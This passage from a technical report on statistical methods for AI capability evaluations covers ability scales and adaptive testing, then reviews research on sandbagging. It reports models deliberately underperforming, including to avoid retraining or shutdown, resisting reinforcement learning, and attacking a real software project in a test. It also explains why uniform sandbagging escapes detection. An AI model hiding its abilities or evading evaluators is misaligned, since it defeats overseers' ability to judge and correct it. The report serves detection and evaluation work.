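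One remedy is to allow for the possibility that the attack is unlike the ordinary tasks. If the evaluator gives this a 10% chance, the three successes raise the estimated rate from 27% to 40%, and the chance that it is above one half from 3% to 31%. After five failures, the same allowance changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point. The results can reveal an unexpected strength but not whether a failed task belongs with the others, so the evaluator has to judge that from the task itself. The evaluator should also report the separate estimate next to the pooled one.

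Measurement layouts can make the same mistake in a less obvious way. One artificial agent in the blind test had object permanence only in tasks where the reward was under a cup. The layout didn't account for task type, so the agent's failures on other tasks counted as evidence that it lacked object permanence altogether. An AI model that is dangerous only with one kind of software could get a falsely reassuring profile in the same way.

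Pooling doesn't correct for an elicitation shortfall that affects the whole campaign either. If a faulty scaffold lowers the results on every task, those results will agree with one another, and pooling will make the low estimate more precise.

### What a neural network could add

The statistical models in HiBayES and AI 800-3, the method of Chen and colleagues, and measurement layouts all have likelihoods that can be calculated. A beta-binomial model's likelihood is a standard formula, and a measurement layout's is the product of the probabilities of each pass and fail. Evaluators can add grading errors, as in the simulator described earlier, and still calculate the likelihood. NPE can therefore at best match the accuracy of MCMC on these models. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) accordingly treats MCMC results as correct when measuring its networks' accuracy.

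NPE can still save time when an evaluator has to repeat an analysis. For the skin lesion data of Habermann and colleagues, testing calibration on 1,000 simulated datasets would take about nine days with Stan but about two hours with a network, including training. Most evaluation campaigns have far less data, so MCMC should run much faster on them and the saving would be smaller.

The two methods also work together. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* starts with the network's posterior, which is fast to compute, and can then correct its errors by using the likelihood to reweight the samples. If reweighting isn't enough for a dataset, the workflow runs MCMC starting from the network's samples.

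NPE could be more accurate only where a conventional model has to leave something out. For example, HiBayES's GAIA model assumes that repeated attempts are independent, given the task and settings. That assumption fails if an agent keeps notes from one attempt to the next, but a detailed simulator could include the notes. Nobody seems to have tested whether this extra detail improves the estimates. A fair test would fit both methods to the same early runs from real campaigns and compare how well they predict the later ones.

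## Ability scales fitted across many AI systems

An AI model may fail a task because the model is weak or because the task is hard. Evaluators can't tell which from one model's results, so they compare many models on overlapping sets of tasks. Once they know how hard the tasks are, they can place a new model on the same ability scale from a few runs.

### How overlapping results make a scale

Suppose every task has a = 1 in the item response formula. Model A passes 73% of runs on an old set of tasks and 50% on a new set, so the new tasks are one unit harder. Model B has attempted only the new tasks and passes 73% of runs, so it is one unit more able than A and should pass about 88% of runs on the old tasks. Chains of overlap like this let evaluators compare models that have no tasks in common.

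The estimates are most reliable when many models have attempted each task. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 openly available models to estimate the difficulty of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With that many answers to each question, the data outweigh the prior. The paper avoids joint maximum likelihood, which finds the abilities and difficulties that together make the results most probable. With that method, each extra model brings another unknown ability, so adding models doesn't eliminate errors in the difficulty estimates. With only two tasks and a = 1, the method makes the gap in difficulty look twice as large as it is, however many models attempt both.

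Dangerous-capability tasks usually have results from far fewer models, and most of those may have failed. If 30 earlier models each had a 2% chance of passing a task, there would be a 55% chance that all of them failed. In that case, the results would show that the task is hard but not how hard.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from different benchmarks, 41 of them in June 2026, into one scale of general capability. On 4 November it switched to a Bayesian model. The expected score of AI model m on benchmark b is

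μ = logistic(α(C − D)),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response formula applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Slopes vary a lot. In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but a rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on the machine-learning test WeirdML.

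Real scores scatter around the expected one. Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1:

score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), where k = (1 − 4σ²)/(4σ²).

σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark's scores when the expected score is 50%, and the standard deviation shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. The prior for a typical σ is centred on 0.1. At that value, the index treats a benchmark score as if it were the pass rate on 25 independent questions, even if the benchmark has thousands. This caution seems sensible because two laboratories can get different scores from the same model by running a benchmark differently.

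The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range. The slopes and the values of σ each have a common distribution across benchmarks, so estimates for benchmarks with few results draw on data from the others through partial pooling. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes nothing, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two values have no uncertainty by definition, and the 90% interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

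Epoch fits the model with NUTS, a standard form of MCMC. A short pilot run estimates how the unknowns are correlated, which makes the main run faster without changing the result. Epoch then requires that the four chains agree closely, that every parameter has the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws, and that there are no numerical warnings that the sampler has missed part of the distribution. If a fit fails these checks, the software runs it for longer. The index doesn't need NPE because the likelihood has a formula and NUTS can fit the model.

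Dangerous-capability evaluations would rarely produce the kind of data Epoch's index uses. Epoch includes an AI model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Twelve successes in twelve runs would give a score of 1, and twelve failures a score of 0, so neither would count towards those four.

### Adding people to the scale

Researchers outside Epoch built their own Bayesian version of the index in 2026 and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both, so the single-scale version leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

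A second version estimates four abilities instead of one. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the single scale did, so the extra abilities reflect something real. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that each new release in a family of AI models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of ten fits placed the human groups and some older AI models differently on agent tasks. Evaluators have even less data, so a profile of several abilities may reflect the priors more than the results.

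The two projects also treat elicitation differently. Epoch takes an AI model's best score on each benchmark, while the independent version treats the same model at each level of reasoning effort as a separate test-taker. The best score is closer to latent capability, but picking the highest of several noisy scores also favors those that were high by luck.

### Predicting difficulty from a question's text

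Estimating a new task's difficulty from results requires running dozens of older models on it, which costs money. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the difficulty from the task's wording instead. A language model turns each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula turns that list into a difficulty. The researchers fitted the formula to answers from 172 AI models on 22 datasets containing about 217,000 questions in total. The predicted difficulties explained the answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question.

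Truong and colleagues' formula predicts a question's difficulty from its text. They call this amortised calibration because most of the work of estimating difficulties happens during the initial training. They then use conventional methods to estimate the AI model's ability. In NPE, "amortised" instead describes a network that turns a campaign's results into a posterior. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by using the predicted difficulties, with an allowance for their errors, in the simulator that trains an NPE network.

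In their headline comparison, Truong and colleagues scored an AI model on 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. Their measure was the chance that a method assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Item response theory scored 0.78. The model's average score got 0.50, which is the most it can get for a single AI model because it gives every question the same probability. The result therefore shows that knowing the questions' difficulties helps to predict which ones a model will answer correctly, but not that the average is a poor measure of ability.

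A similar caution applies to their attempt to predict ability from training compute. They assumed that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute across 67 models, and their predictions scored 0.82 on unseen models and questions. But they also found that much of the predictive power in these data comes from question difficulty, so this score is weak evidence that compute tracks ability closely enough to provide good priors for new frontier models.

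The difficulty of agent tasks is probably harder to predict. Most of the 22 datasets contain short questions whose text holds all the relevant information. But the instructions for attacking a simulated network may be only one sentence long, and the difficulty depends on the network.

### Choosing the next task

With known difficulties, an evaluator can pick tasks that suit the AI model. The usual guide is Fisher information, which measures how much one result will narrow the estimate of ability:

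I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the chance of success. Information is highest when P is 50%. With a = 1, a task that the AI model passes half the time provides 0.25 units of information, and one that it passes 95% of the time provides 0.0475. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. To reach a standard error of 0.5, an evaluator would need 16 well-matched tasks or about 84 easy ones.

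An adaptive test starts with one task, estimates the model's ability from the result, chooses the unused task that is most informative at that ability, and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested this on six language models at many stages of their training, using task difficulties estimated from the results of 102 other models. The table shows each method's average error, in rank positions, when predicting a model's rank on a different benchmark for the same skill.

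| Questions | Random questions, scored by accuracy | Random questions, scored by ability | Adaptive questions, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the gain in this table comes from scoring by ability, but choosing questions adaptively did more to steady the scores. With 100 random questions, scores varied from one stage of training to the next by almost the same amount whether the researchers used accuracy or ability. Adaptive choice cut this variation by about two thirds. It also avoided faulty questions, which tend to separate strong and weak models badly and so have a low value of a. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

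Adaptive testing also reduces the number of tasks needed to evaluate coding agents. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) replayed adaptive tests on recorded runs from SWE-bench Verified, using task difficulties estimated from other runs. With 25 adaptively chosen tasks out of 500, the estimated pass rate differed from the full result by an average of 3.2 percentage points. With 25 random tasks, the average error was 4.8 points using the same statistical model and 7.0 points using the raw pass rate.

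These tests work least well on models stronger than all earlier ones, which are the models dangerous-capability evaluators most need to test. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that the method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question no earlier model solved. A stronger new model soon reaches those questions, and the test can't rank them by difficulty. The scale then has to be updated with the new model's results.

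A model can also sandbag by deliberately failing its first few tasks. It will then get easier ones, and the evaluator may never run the tasks that would have revealed its ability. Evaluators could reserve part of the budget for hard tasks that every model attempts.

### The danger of small and unusual sets of models

Psychologists developed these methods for exams that thousands of people take, but AI benchmarks often test few models on many questions. The models' abilities are also unlikely to follow a bell curve, because laboratories release models in families and many of them cluster together.

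Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took question characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under 18,000 conditions, and tried to recover the values they had put in. They compared four estimators: marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over the unknown abilities; MCMC; variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior; and a neural method with one branch for models and another for questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) had applied the neural method to language models in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

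None of the four was a safe default. The classical estimators could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question characteristics when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. According to Bulut's summary, 30 test-takers were too few to recover the question characteristics well. A typical dangerous-capability task has probably been run on fewer than 30 models, so this is the strongest reason against borrowing difficulties estimated from a few earlier models.

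According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend that users simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether they can recover its parameters. Bulut did so with 160 simulated leaderboards, each with 27 or more runs, and the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. That looks better than the warning suggests, but recovery was easier because the simulated abilities followed bell curves and the statistical model didn't have to estimate a separate value of a for each task. This kind of check also can't reveal whether real abilities are distributed differently, for the same reason that simulation-based calibration can't detect simulator mismatch.

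NPE might help when abilities don't follow a bell curve, because a simulator can draw them from clusters just as easily. The networks for crossed data described earlier have the right structure for a table of AI models and tasks, but nobody seems to have compared them with the four estimators on such data.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

An agent benchmark never tests a language model alone. As the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, the test-taker is a model together with its scaffold, so the estimated ability belongs partly to the scaffold. Bulut splits the ability of each agent into three parts:

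log-odds of success = (model + scaffold + pair) − task difficulty.

The pair term covers effects specific to one combination, such as when developers tuned a scaffold for one family of models. It also absorbs random differences between runs and differences that the labels don't record, such as the number of attempts allowed.

The first dataset contains 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, and the second contains 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows how much of the variation in ability each part explains.

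| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold. The data therefore can't show whether a good result is due to the model or the scaffold, and the estimate depends largely on the prior. The second row is a better guide because it uses only the 35 runs where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. Even there, the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has much more overlap between models and scaffolds, and it supports the same conclusion.

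The pair term is small but clearly not zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored 26% with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best scaffold for the last model will also be the best for the next one.

These figures also suggest how large an elicitation shortfall might be. If scaffold and pair effects follow bell curves, the best of ten scaffolds would raise a model about 0.9 units above its average on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 1.7 units on the better SWE-bench data. A model that passes a task half the time with an average scaffold would pass it about 70% or 84% of the time, respectively, with the best of ten. Some of that gain would be noise, because the pair term includes random variation.

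Using these spreads directly as the prior for the shortfall would be a mistake, because leaderboard entries come from teams trying to get a high score, and their scaffolds may all fall short of what is possible. GPT-4 Turbo's jump of at least 3.8 units on buffer overflows would be nearly seven standard deviations on the Terminal-Bench scale.

Splitting ability in this way hardly improves predictions. For combinations that nobody had tried, Bulut's method was off by 7.4 percentage points in predicting the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, while averaging the same model's other runs was off by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the errors were 4.1 and 4.9 points. The method's advantage is that it gives intervals. For these combinations, the 95% intervals contained the measured ability 94% and 93% of the time on the two benchmarks. For repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold on SWE-bench, they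 contained it only 58% of the time, so runs with identical labels can evidently differ in ways that nobody recorded.

Bad records can also distort the split. Bulut removed two runs whose task results contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6% of tasks solved, but its file listed every task as failed. Keeping both runs would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

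### Two theories of capability

An ability estimate and a pass rate rest on different definitions of capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every benchmark score depends on a theory of capability, which evaluators usually leave unstated. Reporting accuracy amounts to using classical test theory, in which capability is the average score a model would get over the questions, and each observed score is that average plus random error. In item response theory, capability is a hidden trait that produces the answers, and some answers reveal more about it than others.

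Accuracy and fitted ability can rank AI models differently. Suppose a test has five tasks with discrimination a = 2 and five with a = 0.5, all with difficulty 0. Model A passes four of the first kind and one of the second. Model B passes one of the first kind and all five of the second. B has the higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but the maximum-likelihood ability estimate is 0.45 for A and −0.34 for B, because each pass on a high-a task counts four times as much. Both rankings are calculated correctly, but if a real attacker would need to do the second kind of task, B is the more worrying model.

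Rankings by accuracy and by ability often agree. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight kinds of task and found that the two rankings generally matched, though ability separated some models more clearly. On SWE-bench Verified, abilities estimated with a separate *a* for each task correlated at 0.995 with those from a formula that treats all tasks alike. When every model attempts the same tasks and *a* is the same for all of them, accuracy and ability must give the same order. Disagreements become more likely when models attempt different tasks or have unusual strengths.

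A third kind of theory describes capability as a set of separate skills, and Jo and Wilson found that assumptions mattered more for this kind. Some models did badly at recommending films and judging causes but better at recognising sarcasm. When the analysis had no separate skill for world knowledge, those failures lowered the estimates for social reasoning. Adding that skill raised these estimates markedly, even though the models' answers were the same. An evaluator who blames a failed cyberattack on poor planning could be making a similar mistake if the agent merely didn't know how to use one tool.

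Jo and Wilson also doubt that AI models' errors are random in the way all these theories assume. Wording, sampling settings and earlier conversation can shift a model's performance systematically. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks are related, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory. Some researchers would reply that a score only has to predict real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson accept that prediction matters but say that an explicit theory makes failures easier to find. This seems right for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators will hopefully have few real incidents to check their predictions against.

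The hidden trait matches latent capability better, but a figure such as "ability 1.4" means little to someone deciding whether to release a model. Evaluators can convert it into an expected pass rate on a named set of tasks and report both numbers.

### What a general scale says about a dangerous skill

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test because it measures broad capability, not specific skills. Strong models are better at some skills than others. Epoch AI's page of work by the head of the index team, *Alexander Barry*, gives scores from September 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian model. GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On a separate software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Epoch also has a cyber index, where the best model with downloadable weights in October matched the level closed models had reached six to seven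 months earlier. An index for one field is a better guide to danger than a general one, but it still averages over many skills within that field.

A general ability scale adds very little to an evaluation campaign when the direct evidence is good. Suppose a dangerous skill varies between AI models with a standard deviation of 2 units and has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability. Knowing a model's general ability exactly would reduce the standard deviation to 1.2. Twelve runs on well-matched tasks with a = 1 and good elicitation would reduce it to about 0.55 without the general scale and 0.52 with it.

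The general scale is more useful as a check on elicitation. Suppose that, based on a model's scores on other benchmarks, the scale predicts that it will pass 60% of the campaign's runs, with the same uncertainty of 1.2 units, but the model fails all ten. If elicitation worked, that would happen only about 2% of the time. This suggests that something went wrong, so the evaluators should look for refusals, a faulty scaffold or sandbagging before they conclude that the model is harmless. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a related idea in its analysis of eight safety benchmarks, where it flags unusual response patterns.

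The gap can also have innocent explanations. The developer may have removed hazardous material from the training data, so the model really is weaker at biology than expected from its general score. Or the general score may be too high because developers optimise for popular benchmarks, a bias that Epoch acknowledges in its index. The evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap alone.

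A low general score is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can score low and still be very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly on protein sequences might fail almost every general benchmark and still help someone design a toxin. It might also be missing from the index, which only includes models with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

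## Experiments with models whose hidden ability is known

When a model scores poorly in an evaluation campaign, the evaluator usually can't find out how much ability the campaign missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by prompting or training a model to do badly at a task it does well. Because they know how well the model did the task before, they can compare an estimate of its ability with the true value. These experiments are the closest to a direct test of a capability posterior, although most have tested ways of detecting or undoing the hiding.

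### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced the standard design, in which researchers train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. An evaluator without the password sees a weak model and tries to estimate the hidden ability. The researchers can use the password to measure that ability and confirm that training hid it without erasing it.

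In those first experiments, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability, even when they came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, often worked too, but less reliably.

### A blind test of auditors' probabilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a team of auditors estimated the probability that each one was sandbagging. The red team locked two of the models, Cedar and Oak, so that they imitated a much smaller model, Cedar on most tasks and Oak only on security challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to arouse false suspicion.

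The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations. They then had 80 more person-hours, during which they could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Auditors' probability without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
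| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |

Under the contest's rules, the auditors were right about one of the five models without fine-tuning and two with it. Their probabilities can be graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability of sandbagging and the truth, counting a sandbagger as 1 and an honest model as 0, so lower is better. The auditors scored 0.63 without fine-tuning and 0.45 with it, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Their real beliefs were probably less extreme than their answers, because to win they had to give sandbaggers a probability of at least 90% and honest models at most 50%. Five models and one team of auditors are also too few to estimate how often auditors in general would be right.

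The error about Yew came partly from a bad prior. Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing but make it look bigger. The auditors expected all five models to be more capable than that small model, so they found Yew's ordinary weakness suspicious. An evaluator who predicts a new model's score from a general ability scale could make the same mistake if the prediction is too high.

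Cedar's wrong answers looked natural because it had learned to imitate a model that really was weak. After the first stage, the auditors concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be deployed. The probes did flag Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

### Patterns in the answers

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines which questions a model passes for signs of hidden ability. In this August 2026 study, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, which had 5,067 usable questions. A pass means a safe response, such as refusing a harmful request, or a desirable one, such as answering a harmless request or telling the truth.

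Three abilities explained 77% of the variation between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling harm that depends on context. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones too, so in an average over all eight benchmarks, their low scores for refusing harmless requests partly cancel their high scores for refusing harmful ones.

With question difficulties estimated from all these models, the researchers could calculate a person-fit statistic, which compares a model's pattern of passes and fails with the pattern expected at its estimated ability. Their statistic is

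l_z = (ℓ − E[ℓ]) / SD[ℓ], where ℓ = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)].

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the chance of a pass at the estimated ability. A very negative l_z means the pattern is improbable for a model of that ability.

In the earlier example, a = 1 and the ten tasks are five easy ones with difficulty −2 and five hard ones with difficulty 2. Any model that passes five of the ten gets an estimated ability of 0. Its l_z is 1.2 if it passes all five easy tasks and no hard ones, −0.8 if it passes four easy and one hard, and −2.7 if it passes three easy and two hard. The researchers flagged any model with l_z at or below −0.87, a threshold that falsely flags 10% of ordinary models.

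One experiment tested the statistic on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied this instruction to every question (uniform sandbagging). Others applied it only to the type of harm the model was worst at refusing, or only when a trigger phrase appeared (selective sandbagging). The statistic flagged 90% of the runs that targeted one type of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the uniform ones. Each figure comes from about 30 runs. The 90% figure, for example, is 28 detections in 31 runs, so the true rate could be from about 75% to 97%.

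Uniform sandbagging is hard to detect because it looks like lower ability. Suppose a model with an ability of 4 holds back by 4 units on every task in the ten-task example. It will usually pass most of the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, just like an honest model with an ability of 0. Both models have the same chance of passing each task, so neither the pattern of answers nor more runs can tell them apart.

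Uniform caution raised the estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units, because the benchmark counts a refusal as a pass. The models therefore looked safer than they were, hiding a willingness to help with harmful requests. The same logic should apply to a hidden skill, but this experiment didn't test that.

Comparing a new ability estimate from 40 questions with the model's earlier one caught 84% of the runs with uniform sandbagging. Combining this comparison with the person-fit test caught 94% to 97% of the runs with each kind of sandbagging. But the comparison needs an earlier estimate from when the model wasn't holding back, which evaluators won't have for a new frontier model. Using both tests also creates more chances for false alarms.

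Without an earlier estimate, a clean person-fit result is weak evidence against uniform sandbagging. If an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model is sandbagging uniformly, a clean result lowers that probability only to 15%. With the same starting probability for sandbagging that targets one type of question, a clean result would lower it to about 3%. These figures may be too optimistic, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts to make the models sandbag and expect models trained to sandbag to be harder to detect.

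The researchers also checked whether a provider was still serving the same model by comparing each model's answers with its earlier answers to the same questions. One model's answers differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, compared with a normal rate of about 2%. Evaluators could use this check to detect whether a provider has changed the model partway through a campaign.

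*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a different test from clinical psychology. A patient who has really lost their memory should score close to chance on a multiple-choice test, so a score far below chance suggests that the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them. In the experiments, small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which gives a score close to chance if the correct answers are evenly spread across positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats this preference as a possible warning sign, but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

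Models trained to sandbag can score far below chance. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used reinforcement learning to make a model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% normally and 4% when it saw such a cue. Someone guessing at random on 25 four-option questions would get at most one right only 0.7% of the time. The best test for sandbagging therefore depends on how the model came to hide its ability, which an evaluator of a real model won't know.

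### A simulated agent with a reason to hide

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025), Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues simulated both the evaluation and the agent. In each of 50 rounds, the agent chooses one of five actions, and more dangerous actions earn it more reward. If its total danger score reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can keep earning rewards freely. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore hold back during the evaluation.

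The researchers compared this agent with a harmless one that always takes the least dangerous action. They simulated 10,000 evaluations of each and tried to tell them apart using a likelihood ratio. The test was almost perfect with a lenient threshold, because the sandbagging agent took several of the dangerous actions the threshold allowed. The test was almost useless when the strictest threshold allowed only one extremely dangerous result and enough reward was available after release, because the sandbagging agent then had to act like the harmless one nearly all the time.

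Dyer and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to detect if the agent doesn't know how strict the test is. Their likelihoods have formulas, but they suggest simulation-based inference, which they didn't try, for more complicated versions where the formulas would be impractical. Their calculation assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how a sandbagging agent would behave.

### How much ability comes back

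Fine-tuning often restores nearly all of the ability that a password lock hides. Le and colleagues locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which lowered their accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 77 to 98 percentage points. Fine-tuning recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model. A method that edits internal activations recovered 94% to 101%, while adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%.

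Other attempts at fine-tuning did much worse. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two password-locked models from an earlier study, which then averaged 28% and 18% accuracy. The same models averaged 58% and 51% when given five worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning may have failed because the training examples came from a general knowledge test. Taylor and colleagues similarly found that training on one task didn't help if a model was hiding its ability only on another.

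Repeating the same fine-tuning can also give very different results. Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it in five separate trials. Its accuracy on a science test averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. An evaluator who fine-tunes only once could therefore, by bad luck, get a model that still scores far below its true ability, and running that model more times wouldn't reveal the problem.

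Reinforcement learning has a more basic weakness, because it can only reinforce successes that the model produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. The share of test cases it passed fell from about 65% to 20%, a shortfall of 2.0 units on the ability scale if a = 1 and the test cases are equally difficult. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the ability in a lightly trained version but had little effect on a thoroughly trained one. About 100 steps of fine-tuning on correct solutions restored both. Developers use reinforcement learning to estimate how dangerous a model could become, so a failure like this could falsely reassure them.

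Nothing the researchers tried worked well in the hardest cases. Le and colleagues combined a password lock with circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations. Activation edits then recovered none of the gap and fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth, although the model still did well with the password. On a similar model from another study, activation edits seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the model's choice of answer letter, but much of the text it wrote was incoherent and the real recovery was about 35%.

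Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by more than the ability it was hiding. In the contest between the red team and the auditors, training on a single correct demonstration restored the performance of both sandbagging models, although the researchers found this for Oak only afterwards because the auditors had run out of time. Training raised Oak's score on the security challenges by 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. It also raised the science test score of Baobab, which was not sandbagging, by 10 points. An evaluator who treated these gains as the amount of hidden ability would have overestimated Oak's sandbagging nearly threefold and wrongly concluded that Baobab was sandbagging.

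Some of the extra gain is new learning. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves. But some of the gain may be ability the models already had that the password didn't draw out. In that case, the "known" ability in these experiments is only a lower bound on latent capability.

### How realistic planted hiding is

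A dishonest developer could train a model much as the red team did, so the experiments are realistic for that threat. Careless training might have a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues give the example of trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppressing it.

It is much less certain that password-locked models resemble a model that underperforms for its own reasons. Such a model might be easier to catch because it might write down its plan while reasoning, or harder to catch if it adapts to the evaluators' methods, which a password-locked model doesn't do. Le and colleagues found that even different kinds of planted hiding have little in common inside the model. An activation edit based on prompted sandbagging recovered about 0% of the ability hidden by fine-tuning. Success against password locks is therefore weak evidence about hiding that arises in other ways.

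Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models that nobody had trained to sandbag. When the researchers told the models only that they were in training and that high capability would lead to shutdown or retraining, most answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid sharing dangerous information. When the researchers gave them much more information and an explicit strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

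In a more realistic version, twelve models could learn about their training by reading files. An automatic judge classified 18% of runs as deliberate underperformance to avoid retraining when the files contained the least information, and 23% when they contained the most. With 240 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. Many models reasoned about their situation without acting on it, so Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can resist training in this way but have little tendency to. The 18% is still high enough that an evaluator shouldn't set the chance of sandbagging to zero, although some of it may reflect the judge's errors.

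A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises when it is being evaluated, and newer models show more signs of recognising this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more such signs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a similar trend. It replays a cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to what they would do outside it. Recognising a test removes one reason to think sandbagging is unlikely, though it isn't evidence of sandbagging.

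### Setting a prior for the shortfall

These experiments are more informative about how often ability stays hidden under a particular kind of elicitation than about the size of the elicitation shortfall. The researchers chose how much ability to hide, so a gap of 77 to 98 points is not evidence of how much a model would hide if it sandbagged without being made to. The planted gaps therefore shouldn't be used directly as a prior for the shortfall.

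An evaluator can use that information by splitting the chance of failed elicitation into ordinary failure and sandbagging. In the earlier example, a capable model passes 30% of runs, an incapable one passes 2%, and the prior probability that the model is capable is 20%. Suppose elicitation has a 5% chance of failing for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty scaffold, and a capable model independently has a 10% chance of sandbagging. After ten failed runs, the probability that the model is capable is 2.0% if fine-tuning always undoes sandbagging and 4.2% if it never does.

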